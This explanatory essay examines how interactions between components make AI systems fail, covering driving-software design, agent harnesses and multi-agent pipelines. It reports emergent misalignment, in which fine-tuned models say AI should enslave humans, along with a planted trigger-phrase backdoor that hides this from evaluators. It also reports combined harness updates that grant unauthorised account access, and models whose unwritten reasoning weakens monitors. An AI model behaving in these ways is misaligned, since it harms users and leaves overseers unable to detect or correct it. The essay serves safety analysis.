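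Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's bound for a full system also contains a term for the chance that the system fails although every part worked. They assume this chance is close to zero and give a sudden tyre explosion as an example. Interaction failures like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander belong in the same term. The argument is therefore a good reason to build in independent backups and test them separately, but it doesn't show how often correct parts fail in combination.

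### A task that joint training could not learn

Another theoretical objection is that the error in the final output may contain too little information to train the earlier components. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) built a simple task to show this. The system receives k pictures, each 28 by 28 pixels and blank except for one straight line of random length, position and angle. A picture's label is +1 if its line slopes upwards and −1 if it slopes downwards. The system must output the product of the k labels, which is +1 if the number of downward lines is even and −1 if it is odd.

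Model v gives each picture a score, and model w combines the k scores into an answer. In the end-to-end version, training used only the correct product. In the other version, it also used each picture's label, so v had its own target. With these labels, the system learned the task within 2,500 training steps for every k tested. Without them, it learned the task for one or two pictures but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 steps.

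A simplified calculation shows why the third picture makes such a difference. Suppose that early in training v gets each slope right 51% of the time. The slope in the first picture can be worked out from the product only by using the slopes in the other pictures, so the feedback on the first picture depends on v's outputs for the others. With two pictures, the feedback is right whenever v's output for the other picture is right, which is 51% of the time. With three pictures, the feedback is right when v's outputs for the other two are both right or both wrong, which happens 0.51² + 0.49² = 50.02% of the time. Distinguishing 51% from chance takes roughly 2,500 examples, while distinguishing 50.02% from chance takes more than six million.

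Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved a general result for an idealised version of the task, with random inputs of d numbers each and a linear rule for the labels. They measured how much the gradient (the set of derivatives that training uses to adjust the weights) varies with the rule that the system has to learn. This variance is at most

G² × O(√(k log d / d))^k

where G limits how strongly the system's output responds to its weights. For large d, the bound shrinks very quickly as k grows, and it holds for any network the engineers choose. The failure therefore doesn't come from a lack of good solutions, since v and w could represent one. The gradient just doesn't point towards it.

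Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, found similar failures in systems whose parts were each easy to train. One experiment chained small modules that each only had to copy one of ten symbols through a layer of four neurons. The training effort grew about tenfold with each added module, and with five modules, eight of ten runs still failed after a billion gradient computations. In another experiment, one module learned how a simulated robot's actions changed its position, while a second chose five moves in advance. When trained together, the modules found the way to the goal in 47 of 100 runs. In the other runs, the robot settled on turning in place, which avoided penalties. Training the first module on random moves and then training the second worked reliably.

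Developers now routinely train networks with far more layers than these experiments had, which does not support the strong interpretation of the results, that joint training breaks down as systems grow. Glasmachers admitted that the examples were "somewhat contrived", and the copying modules lacked the shortcut connections that let signals bypass layers in most large networks today.

A weaker reading fits later practice better, because developers rarely start from random weights and train only on the final output. They often start with parts already trained on other data, or give the intermediate stages their own losses, which is close to what both 2017 papers recommended. The problem also applies to language models that reason in steps and get a reward only for the final answer. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) points out that such rewards don't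 identify which steps were right, and that a later step may compensate for a wrong one. The model can then answer correctly in training despite a faulty step, much as the toy car drives at the right speed with a wrong distance.

### Tasks that compete for the same weights

When two tasks share weights, a change that improves one may harm the other. *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (Seo, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) studies this in small models for robots that move through crowds. A shared network processes the scene, one part predicts where people will walk, and another plans the robot's path.

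Seo and colleagues trained separate copies of a model on each task and looked at which weights in the shared network changed most. Of the weights in either task's top tenth, 8% were in both. Of the weights in either task's top half, 39% were in both. Two randomly chosen halves would overlap by 33% on this measure, so these results are weak evidence of the conflict that Seo and colleagues infer from them.

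Their results from merging the copies are more convincing. Disjoint parameter training alternates between the two tasks, assigning each the weights that matter most to it, and training on a task changes only its assigned weights. The researchers then merged the two copies, keeping only the largest 1% of each task's changes. Finally, they trained the merged model on both tasks together, using weights that had remained inactive. The table shows the average distance between the predicted and actual paths on a dataset of real pedestrians.

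| Model | Planning error | Prediction error | Planned positions within 0.6 m of a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained for planning only | 0.40 m | 1.98 m | 0.78% |
| Trained for prediction only | 0.89 m | 0.50 m | 1.95% |
| Merged after ordinary training | 0.92 m | 0.66 m | 1.85% |
| Merged after disjoint training | 0.40 m | 0.60 m | 0.91% |
| Merged after disjoint training, then trained jointly | 0.36 m | 0.51 m | 0.74% |

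Merging preserved the planning after disjoint training but ruined it after ordinary training. In the same test, DTPP, the planner that Huang and colleagues had improved through joint training, had errors of 0.62 m and 0.77 m, though they had designed it for cars.

These results are limited evidence against joint training. Ordinary merging combines copies that were trained separately, so its failure doesn't show that training on both tasks at once would fail. In the last row, a joint stage improved every measure. The conflict also seems to matter mainly in small models, because larger ones have room to store different skills in different weights. In DriveRX, for example, training on four tasks together improved all of them.

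### Interactions inside a language model

A language model uses the same weights for programming, medical questions and everything else. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new examples, can therefore change behaviour that has nothing to do with those examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant supplied code with security holes without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, saying, for example, that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

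Fine-tuning on the same kind of insecure code didn't have this effect when the users in the examples asked for it for a class on computer security, so the code alone was not the cause. In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only if the request contained a certain trigger phrase. The resulting model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions when the phrase was present and behaved normally otherwise. Evaluators who didn't know the phrase would have missed the problem, so it was a latent failure, although the researchers had planted it.

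Later experiments produced the same effect with other narrow data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, and found it even in a model with half a billion parameters. OpenAI researchers reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that the harmful answers depended on a pattern of internal activity that also appears when a model processes quotes from morally dubious characters. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour, so the damage can be easy to repair once someone notices it.

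Tests of the whole model can reveal such errors, but only if they cover behaviour that nobody expected the change to affect. If one model wrote code and a separate one answered medical questions, retraining the first could not alter the second, and engineers would know which tests to repeat. When both tasks share weights, retraining for code can also change the medical answers, so engineers have to repeat all the tests.

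### Losing the checkpoints

Bianchi and colleagues object that a single network from camera to steering also removes the checkpoints between modules. Waymo could trace its school-bus fault to two named parts of its software, but a single network might have no such parts. According to the review *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), modular systems were still the most widely deployed because end-to-end designs are harder to debug and verify, and their safety is harder to guarantee.

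Wang and colleagues say end-to-end learning has the advantage that nobody has to label intermediate results, such as the past positions of every road user. But without those labels, engineers also have nothing to check the intermediate results against.

Interpretability research tries to recover some of this by working out what the numbers inside a trained network represent. For years, Anthropic's team aimed to break language models down into understandable parts and describe how they interact. The team now concentrates on work that should help with safety within about 18 months, because a complete account has proved difficult (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Translating a model's internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic uses such translations in monitors for its deployed models, but it doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.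 Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or programs can read it without special tools, but this check is getting weaker. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Nobody can yet list the internal parts of the largest networks and how those parts interact, let alone state what each part should do.

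### The dispute among driverless-car companies

Companies that build driverless cars disagree about how much structure to give up. Tesla and Wayve, a British startup, argue for a single network. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, as saying that the company used to build explicit modules "because it was so much easier to debug". Tesla gave them up because "codifying human values was really difficult", and the same difficulty leaves learned components without specifications.

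Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, recalls that when the company started in 2017, the usual approach was to divide driving into "a bunch of different components" and largely engineer them by hand. Wayve instead trained one network for the whole task and argues that such a network adapts more easily to new cities and conditions. Both companies expect simple designs with more data and computing power to win eventually.

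Waymo also trains its system end to end but keeps more structure. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes three large learned parts. The first combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. The second, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is still clear. The third uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to plan the car's path. The parts exchange learned lists of numbers, and training adjusts all of them using errors in the final output. But the system also produces explicit descriptions of objects and road elements that people can read, and a separate validation layer checks every path the planner proposes.

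In August 2026, Waymo called the old arrangement of separate modules for pedestrians, cars and green lights "modular spaghetti" that "becomes unmaintainable at scale". It also warned that a pure end-to-end system may fail in ways nobody can explain. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems were "not able to meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate".

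General Motors has chosen nearly the same compromise. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a shared network trained end to end, with added outputs that people can read, such as maps and the tracks of other road users. Guardrails then check each planned path against physics, the drivable space and safety margins. Agarwal, who directs this work at GM, thinks guardrails around a pure end-to-end system would not be enough, because engineers still could not see how it reached a decision.

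The explicit objects only partly restore a checkpoint. Waymo's engineers can compare the list of objects with what was on the road, but the planner also receives the learned numbers, which may contain information that is missing from the list or contradicts it. So the list could be right while the planner acts on something else. The same applies to GM's design, where the planner uses both kinds of input.

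Waymo's separate validation layer is partly learned, so it has its own error rate, and it can enforce only the limits it has been given or has learned. Waymo already had the layer in December 2025, yet in 2026 it had to recall its cars for driving into freeway construction zones and closed lanes. Still, such a check doesn't require anyone to understand how the planner works, so it is one of the few safeguards that suit any of these designs.

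Each company has a commercial reason for its position. Strict safety standards would favour Waymo, which has a head start of many years, and Axios notes that Waymo's argument raises the standard its competitors must meet. A cheaper route to autonomy would favour Tesla, which relies on cameras alone, and Wayve. According to Understanding AI, investors liked Wayve's pitch enough to give it $1 billion in 2024, and optimism about self-driving has lifted Tesla's share price. GM wants to build everything from basic driver assistance to driverless cars on one system, so it needs a design it can adapt and test for many products.

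They offer little evidence on the question of design. Waymo has the most, but its fleet's safety record shows only that a car with its design can be safe, without showing that a single network would be worse. Thirumalai's claim that pure end-to-end systems fell short would be more relevant, but it came without figures. Elluswamy, Kendall and Agarwal give reasons for their choices but no measurements. None of these statements includes a fair test, which would mean training the same network on the same data with and without the explicit objects and the separate check, then comparing the serious failures.

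The designs may also differ less than the companies suggest. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out that "end-to-end" describes how engineers train a system, and that a system trained this way can still have modules. Wayve's diagram of its single network includes a "safety expert sub-system", and Understanding AI expects Wayve to need more parts that engineers can test separately as it brings its technology to market.

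## Systems assembled from parts that were never trained together

Tesla, Wayve and Waymo can choose how much of a driving system to train jointly because each builds most of its own system. Many developers don't have that choice. A company that builds an assistant around a rented language model usually can't adjust the model's weights, and the search engine, calendar and database that the assistant uses may belong to three other companies.

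### Why joint training is often unavailable

Joint training needs a gradient. In the toy car, the training program could calculate how a small increase in one weight would change the final speed. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey of AI systems with several interacting components, explains that this works inside a neural network because every layer is differentiable, but these systems also contain parts that aren't differentiable. A prompt consists of words, and a word such as "always" can't be increased by a thousandth as a weight can. A search tool returns the same results until the query changes enough to alter them, so the gradient is zero or doesn't exist, as with the detector's 50% threshold. *Optimas* (2025) adds that the adjustable settings differ in kind, from weights to prompts to the choice of model, and that running the whole system for every trial takes a lot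 of computation.

Separate ownership of models and tools is another obstacle. Microsoft Research's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (2025) attributes the progress of recent agents to companies that designed, trained and tested models and tools together, and predicts that this approach will become less effective as agents use more tools from other owners. Many of those tools now connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking language models to outside services. Developers who publish tools this way don't know which models will use them, and every model gets the same tool descriptions.

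Suppose a team of agents can reach GitHub, a site where programmers store code, through a web browser, the command line or GitHub's own MCP tools. Each route works well alone, but if one agent switches to a different version of the code in the browser, the command line stays on the old version, and the next agent may edit the wrong version.

Parts also change at different times, even when one company owns them all. Anthropic, for example, owns both the Claude models and Claude Code. According to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic made three separate changes to its products between 4 March and 16 April 2026, and each made them worse for some users.

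The harness of a language-model agent is the main current example of such an assembly, and it has a large effect on performance. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) notes that different harnesses around the same model can produce a sixfold difference in score on one benchmark. Some agents now also revise their own harness, which researchers call harness evolution. After a task, the agent may save a memory, rewrite part of its prompt or create a new tool, and it keeps these updates for later tasks.

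### Updates that are safe alone and unsafe together

*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with an agent that lets everyone in an authorised group use the bank accounts it has on record. One update to the prompt adds Bob to the group, and another, to the memory, adds an account called BoA. Neither update alone lets Bob use BoA, because he needs to be in the group and the account needs to be on record. Together they let him use it, although nobody decided to allow that.

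*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves more generally that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden goal separately may be able to reach it together if the goal requires a capability from each. The paper concludes that validating components individually gives no formal guarantee for the system, however carefully people design them. That is true of testing each part alone, but the composition rule also requires engineers to check that the specifications fit together. In the Bob example, this check would have required someone to write down who may use which account.

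To look for real cases, Zhang and colleagues took updates to memory, prompts, saved procedures and tools that existing methods had generated without an attacker. They tested pairs of updates on an agent based on the language model Qwen3-32B, running it with neither update, with each alone, and with both. They counted a case only if the agent was safe in the first three configurations and could do its task with each update alone. The table shows how often the agent then acted unsafely with both updates.

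| Benchmark | Cases that counted | Unsafe only with both updates | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo | 157 | 22 | 14.01% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 | 18.18% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 | 1.53% |

They then tried three updates at a time, counting a case only if the agent was safe and useful with every smaller combination. On AgentDojo, 15 of 138 such cases (10.87%) were unsafe with all three updates, as were 3 of 578 (0.52%) on Agent Security Bench. Testing every pair of updates would have missed all 18 unsafe cases.

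These experiments show that such failures occur but give little evidence of how common they are, which Zhang and colleagues did not set out to measure. They constructed the pairings themselves and used only one model. The AgentDojo cases all come from 60 versions of one request to calculate a refund, and every pairing included the same new tool, so the 22 failures may reflect only a few distinct interactions. With 2 failures in 11 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. Only 157 of the 600 AgentDojo pairings met the entry condition. In most of the others, the agent was already unsafe or had become less useful with at most one update, so single-part faults were more common.

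"Safe" here means the tests found no violation. Suppose an agent broke a rule in 2% of its runs regardless of its updates. If researchers ran each configuration once, about 2% of the cases that counted would look like interaction failures by chance. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by inspecting the tool calls and their effects for evidence that the behaviour came from the combination.

### Counting the combinations

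Suppose a harness has accumulated n versions or entries of each of three kinds of part (memories, prompts and tools). There are 3n² ways to combine two parts of different kinds (n² for each pair of kinds) and n³ ways to combine one of each. That makes 3n² + n³ combinations in total, or 1,300 for n = 10 and 1,030,000 for n = 100.

If each combination took a minute to test on a single request, testing them all would take less than a day for n = 10 and almost two years for n = 100. The agent also keeps changing. One new memory adds n² + 2n combinations, which is 120 for n = 10 and 10,200 for n = 100. The formula leaves out combinations of two memories or two tools, though other researchers have found that some of those are harmful too.

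Most of these combinations are presumably harmless, and in many of them the two updates are never active during the same task. So a harmful combination may not cause a failure until long after both updates have passed their tests.

### The same four agents in 24 orders

The arrangement of the parts can matter even when the parts themselves don't change. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026), four agents with fixed roles as regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate judged 5,760 synthetic credit applications. Each agent saw the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last one decided. The researchers tested all 24 orders with two Llama models from 2024, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, and eight orders with Qwen 2.5 72B.

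The paper gives two sets of results. In the main text's section on ordering, the small model's approval rate ranges from 67% to more than 95%, depending on the order, and the large model's varies by 14 percentage points. The appendix table gives 36.4% to 95.4% for the small model and 71.5% to 93.2% for the large one, a range of 21.7 points, and ranges of this size also appear in the main text. Even a 14-point difference would change the decision for at least 800 applicants. With 5,760 applications, random variation in the model's answers could explain only a small part of that.

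Two of these orders had approval rates 21.7 points apart, so they must have led to different decisions on at least 21.7% of the applications. If each application has one right decision, one of the two orders was wrong on at least half of those, or nearly 11% of all applications. Testing the agents separately would not have revealed the problem, because their approval rates were much closer when they decided alone.

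Bajaj and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that safety depends on how agents interact, not on the models' size or alignment (how well their behaviour matches what people intend). Their experiments don't support the part about alignment, because they didn't compare better-aligned models with worse-aligned ones. Approval rates are also an indirect measure of safety.

Model size clearly mattered in another arrangement, in which the four agents assessed each application independently and a fifth model, the judge, combined their recommendations. With the small model as judge, the system approved 98.3% of applicants, including about 95% of those with low credit scores. In the same arrangement with the large model as judge, it approved 81.7%, ranging from 75% of applicants with low scores to 90% of those with high scores.

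Bajaj and colleagues also write that larger models make the effect of order stronger, but in their table the range shrinks from 59 points to 21.7. Agreement between agents did increase with size. Agents based on the large models agreed with each other more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors, while those based on the small model agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20%. The results support the more modest conclusion that developers who test agents one by one, or in only one order, can miss a large effect.

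### Testing the assembled system

Kästner and colleagues recommend testing the whole system even in ordinary software, and suggest that each component come with tests that should pass whatever else is installed. The WordPress weather plugin could include a test that uses a post containing its tag and fails if the smiley plugin interferes. For a learned component, the test could be a set of easy examples, such as clearly visible traffic lights, on which the system must stay accurate after any change to its other parts.

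Zhang and colleagues measured how many of their 43 two-update failures different checks would stop. SHE retests the whole harness after an update, while HarnessLens retests only the behaviour that the update is likely to affect. The researchers also tried checking every action just before the agent takes it. Their own monitor checks the next action only when all the parts in a listed combination are in use. The list contains combinations of parts that have interacted before, or that a smaller language model rates as likely to interact.

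| Check | Failures left, of 43 | Added time per AgentDojo task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 43 | none |
| SHE | 12 | 77 seconds |
| HarnessLens | 14 | 34 seconds |
| Every action | 1 | 104 seconds |
| Monitor for listed combinations | 3 | 33 seconds |

Retesting the whole harness prevented nearly three quarters of the failures, and checking actions during use prevented almost all of them. But the monitor used the same benchmark criteria that had identified the failures. Outside a benchmark, operators would first have to list what the agent must never do, as Leveson asks engineers to do, and the monitor would let through anything they left out.

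A bug in Claude Code shows how an interaction between parts can get past thorough testing in a commercial product. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the model lost its record of why it was doing things. It involved three parts of the system and appeared only in these resumed sessions. Human and automated code reviews missed it, as did tests of single parts and of the whole system, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find the cause.

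On 16 April, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, Anthropic added a prompt instruction limiting the length of the model's messages. The instruction contained no bug in the usual sense, but in combination with other prompt changes it made the model worse at coding. Anthropic found this by removing lines of the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the instruction after four days.

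Anthropic now plans to run broad tests on each model for every change to the prompt, and to release risky changes gradually. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) calls for similar precautions when agents revise their own harnesses, including a way to restore the previous version. Tests will miss some interactions, and gradual release limits how many users encounter them. It suits a coding assistant better than an agent that can make irreversible payments.

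Bajaj and colleagues want developers to test different arrangements as well. Testing every order is feasible for four agents, but eight agents can speak in 40,320 orders. Developers can instead fix one order and test only that, as long as nobody changes it later.

### Optimising parts against the final result

Developers can imitate joint training without a gradient by changing the parts, running the whole system and keeping the changes that improve the final result. In Lee and colleagues' method, a coding agent reads the code, scores and detailed logs of earlier harnesses and writes new ones, which a program then tests. The language model inside the harness stays unchanged. A typical run tries about 60 harnesses. On three text classification tasks, the best one averaged 48.6% accuracy, compared with 40.9% for the best harness designed by people. The median candidate scored 50.0% when the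 coding agent could read the logs, but only 34.6% when it saw just the code and scores.

*HarnessFlow* (2026) reached an average of 83.6% on three benchmarks using GPT-5.4, about three points more than Claude Code, at less than a third of the cost per task. Other methods have a language model criticise the result and pass its comments back through the system as "textual gradients". *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that textual gradients don't work like real ones, and treats the whole process as trial and error.

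Parts optimised this way can come to depend on each other, as jointly trained models do. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), optimisation raised a small model's success rate on a software security benchmark by 36.1 percentage points. Removing the new instructions lowered the rate by 35.5 points, removing the three new tools lowered it by 30.4, and removing the memory notes lowered it by 17.8. These losses add up to 83.7 points, more than twice the gain, so most of the benefit came from the parts working together. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) similarly describes a ledger that had no measurable effect alone but helped when the agent also had a file of lessons.

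Parts can also duplicate each other's work. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), three of four new parts each raised the score when added alone, and their gains sum to 11.1 points, but the harness with all four gained only 7.3. The paper attributes this to several parts making the agent recheck its work, which wasted steps. The 11.1 points leave out the fourth part, a new system prompt that lowered the score when added alone, so the comparison is not quite fair.

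Some evidence suggests that prompts hardly interact. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, wrote ten prompts for each agent in a two-agent pipeline and tested all 100 pairs on 30 questions. They repeated this for three tasks and two models. If the prompts don't interact, a pair's average score is the overall average plus a fixed amount for each prompt. The scores fitted this pattern well, as interaction accounted for at most 2.15% of the variation and was never statistically significant. Choosing the best pair instead of each agent's individually best prompt gained 0 to 3.3 points.

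Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that training makes language models tolerant of differences in wording, so the second agent responds to the content of the first agent's output rather than its phrasing. This seems plausible for prompts that vary in tone or strategy. Their study is weaker evidence about memory and tools, and they expect more interaction where agents share data or feed results back to each other. A test of average scores on 30 questions would also miss a dangerous interaction that occurs on one request in a thousand.

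They also tested six ways to optimise the prompt of a single agent, and 49% of the 72 runs scored worse than the unchanged prompt. All six methods helped on one task, which required an answer format that the model could produce but didn't use by default. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) reports that optimising prompts for teams of agents can bring significant gains, but the gains depend on the task, workflow and team size.

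A system's average score can also rise while it stops solving some tasks. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compares optimised and original harnesses over many attempts at the same tasks. On a legal classification test, a 20-billion-parameter model with an optimised harness beat a 120-billion-parameter model with the original one by 16 points on a single attempt. With 64 attempts per task, the smaller model solved 56% of the tasks and the larger model solved 60%. The optimisation mostly made the smaller model more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes. With the optimised harness, the smaller model solved seven tasks that it hadn't solved with the original, but failed four of the 53 that it had.

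Developers can include safety in the result they optimise. *SafeEvolve* (2026) did so and also retrained the model together with its harness, which requires control of the weights. This gave a score for harmful behaviour of 12.3, compared with 16.8 when only the harness was changed. Retraining a small model without the evolving harness raised its harmful score from 56.5 to 63.8 and more than halved its usefulness under attack. These are again average scores on known tests, so they are weak evidence about rare failures.

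### Isolating the parts

Designers can prevent some interactions without predicting them by limiting what the parts can do to each other. For example, Android keeps each app away from other apps' files and internal data, and lets apps communicate only through channels the operating system controls. Kästner and colleagues think designing for isolation and default rules is probably the most powerful strategy against unforeseen interactions, but they note that designers rarely want complete isolation because the parts have to work together.

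Agent tools often aren't kept separate even by name. Microsoft Research examined 1,470 MCP servers, programs that each offer a set of tools, and found 775 tools that shared a name with another tool. The name "search" appeared on 32 servers. An agent connected to two of these can't tell from the name which tool it is calling. Claude Code avoids the problem by adding a unique prefix to each name, and a toolkit from OpenAI reports an error and leaves the developer to resolve the clash. Neither measure helps in the GitHub example, where the tools have different names but act on the same code.

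The independent votes in the experiment by Bajaj and colleagues also isolated the agents. No agent saw another's opinion, so order had no effect. But the judge then had to settle every disagreement, and the small model did this by approving almost everyone. Isolation leaves fewer places where parts can interact, which makes the remaining ones easier to test but also more important.

### Default rules for conflicts

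A default rule settles conflicts that nobody foresaw individually. For example, a car can take the lowest of several proposed speeds. This rule works because all the proposals are on one scale and designers usually know which direction is safer. For a smart home, Kästner and colleagues suggest averaging conflicting target temperatures. Averaging would be a bad rule for a car if one component proposed stopping and another proposed continuing at 60 mph.

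Caution also leads to more wrongful rejections as the number of parts grows. Suppose a bank replaced the judge with a rule that any agent can veto a loan, and each of four agents wrongly rejected 5% of good applicants, independently of the others. The bank would then reject about 18.5% of good applicants.

A default rule also needs a signal that something is wrong. MCP lets a tool mark its response as an error, so a developer could tell an agent to stop whenever it receives a marked response. In Microsoft Research's survey, 5,983 responses had no such mark, but GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 of them (59%) described errors, and an agent following the rule would have continued after those responses.

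The two updates in the Bob example don't conflict, so a rule for settling conflicts would not apply. One update concerns a person and the other an account, and both can be carried out as written. A useful default would have to apply to the result, for instance by requiring human approval whenever somebody gains access to an account for the first time. That rule would stop Bob whichever combination of updates had let him in, but somebody has to know beforehand that access to accounts needs protecting.
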